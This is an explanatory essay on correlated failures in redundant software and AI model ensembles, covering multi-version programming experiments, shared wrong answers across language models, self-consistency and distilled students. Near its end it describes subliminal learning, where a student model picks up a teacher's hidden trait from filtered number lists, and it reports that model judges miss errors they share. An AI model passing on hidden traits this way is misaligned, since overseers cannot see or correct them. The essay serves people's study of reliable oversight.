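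*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that switched to a fallback when independently written programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, which reshape the wing for take-off and landing. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the control system disconnected after a set delay, and backup procedures allowed the crew to fly on and land safely. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither fallback required anyone to work out which program was right, but a mistake shared by both programs would not trigger it.

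Analyses of N-version programming usually assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Students at two American universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It uses the results to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

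Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because a common set might have filtered out faults that several programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust. Each program produced 241 yes-or-no results per input, and any difference from the trusted program's results counted as a failure.

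Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and even the worst program was right on 99% of inputs. However, the programs often failed on the same inputs.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In total, two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the expected number would have been about 126, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number is 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

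Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so shared teaching at one university does not explain the shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. Another Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two California programs failed on all 71.

Critics blamed the students' working methods and suggested that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the critics had not tested independence in their own experiments, and that a NASA experiment with 20 programs had since confirmed the result. Knight and Leveson had always limited their conclusion to the one task they studied.

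### Why the failures coincided

The 27 programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. Some of the others were slips, such as using the wrong index for a list. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson describe came from misunderstanding the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but at least two programmers handled only one of these cases.

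Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. The straight-line fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those same inputs. Comparing these two programs would reveal the fault on the other 194. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

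Programs with different mistakes can also fail on the same input. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains one way this happens, called error masking. In the launch task, a condition holds if any one of several groups of radar points satisfies it. A program that misjudges one group still gives the right answer when another group satisfies the condition. The programs' errors therefore become visible on the same inputs, those where no other group satisfies the condition.

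Suppose this is true of 1% of inputs, and two programs each misjudge the remaining group 10% of the time, independently of each other. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. Both fail on 0.01%, which is 100 times the 0.0001% expected if their visible failures were independent. Because the condition is either true or false, the programs give the same wrong answer when both fail. Bishop thinks the launch task may be close to a worst case for this effect.

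### Hard inputs and joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs tend to fail together even if their authors work in complete isolation. Let $d(x)$ be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input $x$. For a fixed input, two such programs fail independently, so both fail with probability $d(x)^2$. On a random input $X$, the probability that both fail is the average of this:

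$$P(\text{both fail})=E[d(X)^2]=\bigl(E[d(X)]\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}[d(X)].$$

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is the variance of $d$, which is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than they would be under independence.

For example, suppose $d$ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A randomly chosen program fails on 1% of inputs, so independence predicts that two programs both fail on 0.01%. They actually both fail on $0.02\times0.5^2$, or 0.5%, fifty times as many. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that the first program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a second failure more likely. Here, the second program fails on 1% of all inputs but on half of those where the first one fails.

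In the same model, the probability of an undetected error in a larger ensemble with a unanimity rule is at most the probability that all $k$ programs fail, $E[d(X)^k]$. In the example, this limit falls from 0.5% with two programs to 0.25% with three and 0.06% with five, but with five programs the system defers nearly all the hard inputs.

Adding programs does not make majority voting more accurate in this example. Each program is as likely to be wrong as right on a hard input, so the majority is wrong on 1% of all inputs for any odd number of programs. If $d$ were 0.6 on the hard inputs, adding programs would make the majority wrong more often, as Eckhardt and Lee show in a similar case. Requiring unanimity would still let fewer errors through with each added program.

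Even when voting helps, assuming that programs fail independently greatly exaggerates the benefit. Eckhardt and Lee chose a range of difficulties that they considered reasonable, with an average failure rate of 0.02%. Voting then needs 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, for example with different languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, and for one program from method A and one from method B,

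$$P(\text{both fail})=E[d_A(X)]\,E[d_B(X)]+\operatorname{Cov}[d_A(X),d_B(X)].$$

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard with one method tend to be easy with the other. Suppose $d_A$ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs, $d_B$ is 0.5 on a different 2%, and both are 0 elsewhere. The two programs then never fail together, although they would do so on 0.01% of inputs if their failures were independent. A rule that defers on disagreement would catch every error and defer 2% of inputs.

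Bishop describes faults that behaved this way in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. One program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the corresponding fault in another program only a wrong 0, so the two outputs were never wrong together. But other pairs of faults in the same experiment caused joint failures far more often than would be expected if the programs failed independently, mostly because of problems in the specification. Choosing different methods does not guarantee negative covariance either. In the experiments Bishop reviewed, the choice of programming language had little to do with how often programs shared faults.

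### Programs written by AI agents

Writing many versions used to require many programmers. Coding agents, which use language models to write, run and correct programs, have made this much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the launch experiment with agents built on 23 models. They gave each agent the original specification and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. They then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

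Of these, 27 never failed, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The published counts imply that the same 18 programs failed on 419 of those inputs. Using different languages or agents did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

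Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, while the smallest circle that contains them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. Some other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles.

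Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, counting a failure whenever at least two of the three were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and 11,844 groups had no failures. Most of those groups (10,296) had none because at least two of their programs never failed individually, so the majority was always correct.

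In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of smaller tasks. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt, and kept only the programs that passed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of faulty programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 72% did.

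The study measured reliability as the share of cases in which the output is right on every test for a problem. Reliability rose from 88% for one program to 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five, less than half the gain that independent failures would have brought. Combining different models made more difference than varying the language or the prompt. Groups of three from a single model achieved 27% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for mixed groups. Even so, the best pair of models reached 97%, slightly below the 98% of the best single model. The study left out the largest models, and stronger ones might share fewer failures.

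Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same misconception. They used only overall measures of a grid, such as its dimensions, and ignored how its values were arranged. The researchers call this variety an illusion of diversity, but it is useful for deferral because programs with the same misconception still disagree if they fail on different inputs.

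### Deferring instead of voting

These voting results underestimate how many errors disagreement can catch, because two wrong programs can outvote one that is right. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 4,590 groups of three contained two of the 18 programs that shared a failure and one program that was right on the 419 affected inputs. Voting gave the wrong answer on all 419, but deferring whenever the programs disagreed would have caught every error. In another 816 groups, all three programs came from the 18, so deferral might have caught none.

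The published failure counts from both launch experiments are enough to calculate averages over all possible pairs and groups of three.

| Average per million inputs | 27 programs by students | 48 programs by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| One program is wrong | 702 | 387 |
| Most of three programs are wrong | 37 | 131 |
| Both of two programs are wrong | 13 | 57 |
| All three programs are wrong | 1.1 | 20 |
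| One or two of three programs are wrong, so the system defers | 2,070 | 990 |

The figures for two or three programs all being wrong are upper limits on undetected errors, because wrong programs can give different outputs, which reveals the error. For the students' programs, running two and deferring when they disagree would let through about a third as many errors as a vote of three, and would defer only 0.14% of inputs. This fits Bishop's estimate that a pair with a safe fallback can have as little as a third of the risk of three programs that vote.

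The agents' programs were wrong about half as often as the students', but three of them were all wrong on the same input 18 times as often. As in the earlier three-member example, the ensemble with more shared errors would defer fewer inputs. The two experiments used separately generated random inputs, so the comparison is approximate.

The number of undetected errors also depends on which outputs the system compares. Both launch experiments compared all 241 results. If a system compared only the final yes-or-no decision to launch, any two programs that decided wrongly on the same input would agree. Comparing intermediate results can reveal more errors, but it can also cause needless deferrals when two correct programs round numbers differently. To prevent this, Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers to a limited precision.

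Developers can also look for disagreements before a system goes into use. In a repeat of the reactor experiment that Bishop describes, researchers examined all three programs whenever any two differed, and found 31 of 33 distinct faults. In a study of the launch programs, researchers counted a fault as found only if a majority vote identified the faulty program, and they found 18 of 27. The two studies tested different programs, so the voting rule may explain only part of the gap, but a vote can miss a fault that two of three programs share.

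Deferring when programs disagree requires something that can safely take over. Eckhardt and Lee recognised that a system could pass a detected failure to a "higher authority", but assumed that no such authority could cope in critical applications, so they counted detected and undetected failures alike. A railway can stop its trains, but an aircraft in flight still needs working controls. Bishop describes an Airbus design that uses several pairs of programs. If the two programs in a pair disagree by too much, that pair shuts down and another pair with a different mix of software takes over.

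## Wrong answers that different language models share

In the launch experiments, each program returned 241 results for an input, so when two programs failed on the same input, a difference in any of those results could still reveal the failure. A language model answering a multiple-choice question returns a single letter, so two wrong models have few ways to differ.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, separates failing together from giving the same wrong answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers a given question correctly, which varies from question to question, and let $s$ be the probability that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. For $M$ models,

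$$P(\text{all agree on one wrong answer})=s^M\,E\bigl[(1-p)^M\bigr].$$

The factor $E[(1-p)^M]$ is the probability that all the models fail. It is high when some inputs are hard for every model, as happens with independently written programs. Suppose four models all fail on 5% of questions. They agree on a wrong answer for 0.3% of questions if $s$ is 0.5, and for 3.3% if $s$ is 0.9. The second ensemble therefore has about ten times as many undetected errors, even though its models fail together just as often.

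### How often two wrong models agree

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The measure excludes correct answers, so two models do not score high just for being accurate. The answers came from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, average pair | Expected from random errors |
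|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance level is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. In a third data set, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65, although such ratings are partly a matter of opinion.

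Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. An ensemble that defers only when these two models disagree would let through nearly all the questions that both get wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the models, so an operator who chose them because they came from different companies would have no warning of this.

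A regression related each pair's agreement rate to features of the two models. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than a shared developer, which raised the rate by only 2 percentage points. The predicted rate for two models from different companies is 60% if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared base architecture added 8, and a one standard deviation increase in both models' accuracy added 5. Models of similar size also agreed more. These features explain 61% of the variation between pairs on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face.

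### Why accurate models share more of their errors

Accurate models could share more errors even if their training did not make them alike. Suppose every model chooses the same misleading option on 5% of four-option questions. On the other questions, models err independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate on ordinary questions | 30% | 5% |
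| Questions both get wrong | 13.6% | 5.2% |
| Questions with the same wrong answer from both | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 58% | 97% |
| Kept answers that are wrong | 14% | 5.6% |

As models improve, they stop making scattered errors but still make errors on misleading questions. Agreement on errors rises from 58% for the weaker pair of models to 97% for the stronger pair, although the stronger pair has fewer undetected errors. Deferring inputs on which the models disagree lowers the error rate from 34% for one weak model to 14% among the weak pair's kept answers, but only from 9.8% to 5.6% for the strong models.

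The arithmetic is the same if the 5% are questions with a wrong answer key, but then the models agree on the right answer and it is wrongly counted as an undetected error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models to flag suspicious questions on seven benchmarks. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues tested three models on 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of the questions, every readable answer was the same option, but the key listed a different one. The team treats these 134 only as candidates for human review, because models also share real mistakes.

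Errors in the answer key do not fully explain why models share wrong answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

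Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that similarity rises with accuracy, using a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that answers drawn from the two models match, averaged over questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two equally accurate models that err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right on 80% of four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2+0.2^2/3$, or 0.653. If they fail on the same 20% of questions, CAPA is 1 when they always choose the same wrong option and 0.42 when they always choose different ones. An older measure called error consistency is 1 in both cases, because it depends only on whether each answer is right. CAPA is therefore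 more useful for deferral, but it is still clearly positive in the second case, where disagreement would reveal every error.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity, measured by CAPA, was higher in the more accurate groups. The data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two results are not fully independent. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and Goel and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not explain the trend. Misleading questions could still explain it, because a question can be hard without having one especially tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose those more often.

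### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure seems to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, which is higher than the share of pairs of failing models that agree. For example, if nine out of ten failing models choose the same option, only 80% of pairs agree.

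A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with an average of 74.6% for the individual models. The vote beat 11 of the models, but not the best one. Manrique and colleagues conclude that higher reliability has to come from better models or from giving models the relevant legal texts, rather than from consensus.

All 15 models were right on 95 questions, and none was right on five. A rule that defers a question unless all the models give the same answer would therefore keep at most 100 questions, with at most five answered wrongly, but it would defer at least two thirds of the questions. Some of the five questions that every model got wrong were poor tests of legal knowledge. One referred to a document that the models had not received, and another was ambiguous. For two more, the right answer was an option such as "none of the above", and models tended to choose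 a concrete option instead.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' view that the models collectively know the answers. The study also found that models cluster by ability rather than by developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison counts agreement on correct answers, so accurate models would look similar even if their errors were unrelated.

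### Repeated answers from one model

Instead of using several models, a developer can ask one model the same question many times. The most common answer becomes the output, a method called self-consistency, and the share of answers that match it serves as a confidence score. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this score on 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The participants collected 50 answers per question from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

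Agreement was higher when the majority answer was right, but the link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 across the 12 combinations of model, prompt and test. The table shows what would happen on GPQA if a system kept only answers with at least 80% agreement. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Kept | Wrong, all answers | Wrong, kept answers | Share of all errors kept |
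|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 48% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 42% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% | 71% |

The full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, but its consistent answers were often wrong. Deferring 23% of the questions would reduce its error rate only from 52% to 48%. For 28% of the questions it received, every participant who tested it got a consistently wrong answer, so these errors did not come from chance or from one person's prompt. Ding notes that a few of the questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled, which inflates the figures.

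GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and was not trained to reason at length before answering, so the 48% does not describe current models. Ding also ran a small check on three newer Claude models, collecting ten answers from each model to each of 48 GPQA questions. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 20% were wrong for Sonnet 4.6, 36% for Opus 4.7 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. Ding then compared each Claude model with GPT-4.1 on 46 shared questions. When both models were wrong, Haiku chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of 15 questions, Sonnet on 10 of 14 and Opus on 6 of 12. The rate expected by chance is between 27% and 38%, and the result for Opus could still be chance.

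In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang and Gondara (2026) asked two families of frontier models several altered versions of financial questions. Of all the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, so deferring only answers below that threshold would miss most of the errors. In more than three quarters of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

Answers from different models share fewer errors than repeated answers from one model. In the numerical estimation study, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. By the earlier formula for correlated votes, 30 answers from one model count as 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models count as 1.65. For each of 30 competition problems, Liu took 12 solutions written by one model and compared two ways of picking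 a final answer. The most common answer among the 12 was right on 11 problems, while a panel of models from four developers picked the right answer on 17. On GPQA, where the models shared more misconceptions, the panel's advantage was not statistically significant.

### Answer letters, seeds and prompts

Models can also appear to share gaps in knowledge because of the way a test presents its questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what their overall skill would predict. Such a group might reflect knowledge that some of the models lack. To test this, Ali moved the answer options of 500 questions to new letters. If missing knowledge explained the groups, they should have stayed the same, but the strongest grouping followed the letter of the correct answer.

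Much of this effect came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time and so had misleadingly high accuracy on questions where "A" was correct. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the correct answer in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed preference among positions has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. The remaining structure was barely significant and depended mainly on two pairs of closely related models, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B.

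Ali also ran single models repeatedly. No groups of questions appeared when every answer had its own random seed, but groups did appear when all the questions in a run shared a seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt. One model copied the answer letters of the examples. Ensemble members that receive the same examples might therefore make the same mistakes, although Ali tested this only within single models.

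Letter preferences could also inflate the agreement rates that Kim and colleagues measured. Two models that guess on every question and choose "A" 70% of the time would pick the same wrong option on 62% of the questions they both get wrong, about the same as the HELM average. But such preferences matter most when models guess. More accurate models guess less, yet they shared more of their errors, so letter preferences probably do not explain that trend. In a deployed ensemble, a shared letter preference would still cause undetected errors. Giving each member the options in a different order would turn many of these errors into disagreements with little extra effort.

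### Choosing members

The best way to judge a possible ensemble is by the share of labelled inputs on which its members give the same wrong answer. Suppose an operator wants a partner for a model that is wrong on 20% of questions. Candidate A is also wrong on 20%. Both models fail on 12% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those, so 9.6% of all questions are undetected errors. Candidate B is wrong on 30%. With B, both models fail on 14% of questions but give the same wrong answer on only 45% of those, so undetected errors fall to 6.3% of all questions. B therefore leaves fewer errors undetected, even though it is less accurate and fails together with the first model more often. However, choosing B raises the deferral rate from 18% to 30%.

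Labels are expensive, so a test that did without them would help with a first selection. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the way 38 models write. They compressed pairs of answers to 100 open-ended prompts, first separately and then together. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of text $x$, the distance between two texts is

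$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

For example, two texts that compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,700 bytes together have a distance of 0.58. Patterns that the texts share reduce the distance by making the joint file smaller. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes of each answer and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled texts could explain, leaving only differences in byte order.

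Models that were further apart by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The adjustment for chance also allowed for questions with a tempting wrong option. The average rank correlation was only −0.22, so the distance is a weak predictor of how many wrong answers any one pair shares. Tieman and Markou did not test whether ensembles chosen using this distance perform better.

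How often models share a wrong answer also depends on the form of the answer. Liu's panel never agreed on a wrong answer to the 60 AIME problems, where a wrong answer can be any of hundreds of numbers. On multiple-choice tests, it agreed on a wrong answer to 3% of the questions in GPQA and 14% of those in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. The multiple-choice figures need some caution, since the panel's majority was right on only 37% of GPQA questions, while Ding measured 63% for one of the panel's members on a sample of the same test. Still, asking for a number or a short answer where possible, instead of a choice between options, gives models that are wrong more ways to differ.

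Choosing an ensemble's members well matters more than adding more of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models judging other models' answers counted as about 2.2 independent votes and was not meaningfully better than its best member.

If another language model supplies the labels for all these measurements, its labels need checking. Kim and colleagues used strong models to judge weaker ones and found that the judges overstated the weaker models' accuracy, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. An operator who used the large fallback model to check kept answers would miss the errors that the fallback shares with the ensemble. A person needs to check at least a sample of the unanimous answers, including some that the fallback also accepts.

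## Students distilled from one teacher

Language models trained separately by different companies still share many wrong answers. Students distilled from one teacher have more in common, because they learn from the same model's outputs, usually for the same inputs, and often start from the same weights. Deferred inputs also usually go to the teacher, which the students learnt to copy.

Suppose a large model checks whether a pharmacy can safely fill a prescription, and a developer distils it into three small students. The students can fail in four ways.

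| Failure | Example | Do the students differ? | Is the teacher right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting error | One student misreads an unusual abbreviation | Usually | Usually |
| Coverage gap | The distillation data contained no prescriptions for children | Sometimes | If it learnt about them elsewhere |
| Dropped exception | Every student loses the rule that a common drug is dangerous for people with a rare enzyme deficiency | No | Yes |
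| Inherited error | The teacher has a dose limit wrong | Rarely | No |

Deferring to the teacher on disagreement corrects an error only if the students differ and the teacher is right. It therefore works well for fitting errors and less reliably for coverage gaps. It does nothing for a dropped exception, where the teacher is right but the students agree on a wrong answer, and little or nothing for an inherited error, which came from the teacher.

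### How closely students match their teacher

A student usually learns from all the teacher's probabilities, not just its top answer. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a dog and a 25% chance of showing a wolf, the student also learns that the two look alike. For each input $x$, training reduces

$$-\sum_c p_T(c\mid x)\log p_S(c\mid x),$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to label $c$. This is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal, so perfect training would make the student match the teacher on every distillation input.

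Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how far real students fall short of matching their teachers. Their main measure of fidelity is the share of test images on which the student's top answer matches the teacher's. A small network that classified handwritten digits matched its teacher on over 99% of images. When they distilled an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks into a single ResNet-56 on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, the best of several training recipes reached a fidelity of only 86%.

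The student's size was not the main cause. In a simpler test, a ResNet-20 network learnt from another ResNet-20, so a perfect copy was possible, but ordinary training did not find it. After 300 passes through the training images, the student matched the teacher on 79% of them, and after 5,000 passes on 83%. When the researchers instead started the student three eighths of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights, it reached nearly 100%.

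These figures compare a student with its teacher, so they only limit how much two students can differ. If each student departs from the teacher on 14% of images, the two can disagree on between 0% and 28% of images. If the departures are independent and never lead to the same wrong label, the students disagree on 26% of images, and deferring the images they disagree on catches every departure. Fort and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights often disagree, and separately trained students probably do too.

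Much of the agreement may come from the networks' similar designs and training images rather than from the teacher. Stanton and colleagues also trained students on the outputs of a second, independently trained teacher, and these students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as closely as its own students did.

When a student fails to match its teacher on an input, deferring that input to the teacher usually helps because the teacher is normally more accurate. But when the two models had the same design, the student was sometimes more accurate. Its departures from the teacher were then improvements on average, so deferring those inputs would have made the system worse.

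Distilled language models also copy their teachers imperfectly. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation improved mathematics results by about 10% for the smallest Qwen model, but by only 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model. On two sets of simple arithmetic problems, small students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher 89% and 95% of the time. Agreement with the teacher was not significantly linked to accuracy on four of six mathematics tests, and on the other two, students that agreed more with the teacher were less accurate.

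Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of students and teachers, and found that students often reached right answers by different steps. An ensemble that compared whole solutions would therefore defer many correct answers, so comparing final answers makes more sense. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students' fidelity to their teachers stayed below 100% across several datasets and at every dataset size tested, so too little data does not seem to explain the imperfect copying either.

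### Inputs that the distillation data did not cover

A teacher may have learned more than its outputs on the distillation data show. In the tank parable, suppose the teacher recognises the tanks, but brightness also predicts the labels it gives the distillation pictures. Students will disagree about a Soviet tank under cloud only if they learn different features. If they do disagree, the teacher can supply the correct label.

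Experiments with independently trained models show that chance can decide which feature a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes models for images, medical records and language that did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, which included using altered images and breaking results down by group. They differed even where only an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, had changed.

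The same paper contrasts this with faults that retraining is likely to repeat. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Ink predicts the diagnosis well in such photographs, so any network trained on them is likely to learn to use it. None of these models were students of a common teacher. Students are trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which could make them more alike than models trained on plain labels.

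*Uninformed Students* (2019) uses student disagreement more directly, to detect defects in images. A teacher network describes each small region of an image by a list of numbers. Several students, with the same design as the teacher but different random starting weights, are trained on images without defects to predict these numbers. The method can then detect a region that looks unlike the training images because the students' predictions vary widely or their average is far from the teacher's output.

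Only the spread among the students can serve as a low-compute deferral signal, because measuring their distance from the teacher requires running the teacher on every input. But that distance can reveal a region where all the students make the same wrong prediction, and it works even with a single student.

### Exceptions that every student drops

A student can fail on a rare case even if the distillation data include it. In the earlier seed example, a single threshold could not represent soil that is too hot for the seeds. Students with one threshold each would all get that case wrong, however many labels they learnt from, while a teacher with two thresholds would get it right.

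Neural networks are far more flexible than a single threshold. Stanton and colleagues found that making students larger hardly improved their match to an ensemble teacher, so a small size may not often force students to drop an exception. Students could still fail to learn one, because a rule that matters for 0.2% of inputs has little effect on the average loss. Whether they miss the same exceptions then depends partly on chance. If each student independently has a 90% chance of missing a given exception, all three miss it in 73% of ensembles. If the chance is 50%, all three miss it in only 12.5% of ensembles, and the students disagree in 75%.

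The evidence is indirect, because average fidelity does not show on which inputs the students differ from their teacher. A student with 86% fidelity differs from its teacher on 14% of inputs, 70 times as many as a rare exception covering 0.2% of inputs. A direct test would be to add a known rare rule to a teacher, distil many students from it and count how many lose the rule.

### Errors and traits that students inherit

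Students distilled from one teacher learn its mistakes as well as its correct answers. If a teacher that checks prescriptions always allows too high a dose of some drug, every student trained on its outputs learns to allow it too. The students then agree, so their disagreement can't signal that the prescription should be deferred. Deferring it to the teacher would produce the same wrong answer.

Students can also inherit a trait unrelated to their training data, an effect called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a teacher to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student had the same starting model as the teacher but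 was never told to love owls. After training, it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting model. A simplified version of the argument uses one step of training. Suppose the student has the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

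$$\Delta^{\top}\bigl(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\bigr)=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This applies to every student with the same starting weights, so several students could acquire the same trait. But the argument covers only small steps and doesn't determine how strongly a student will show the trait.

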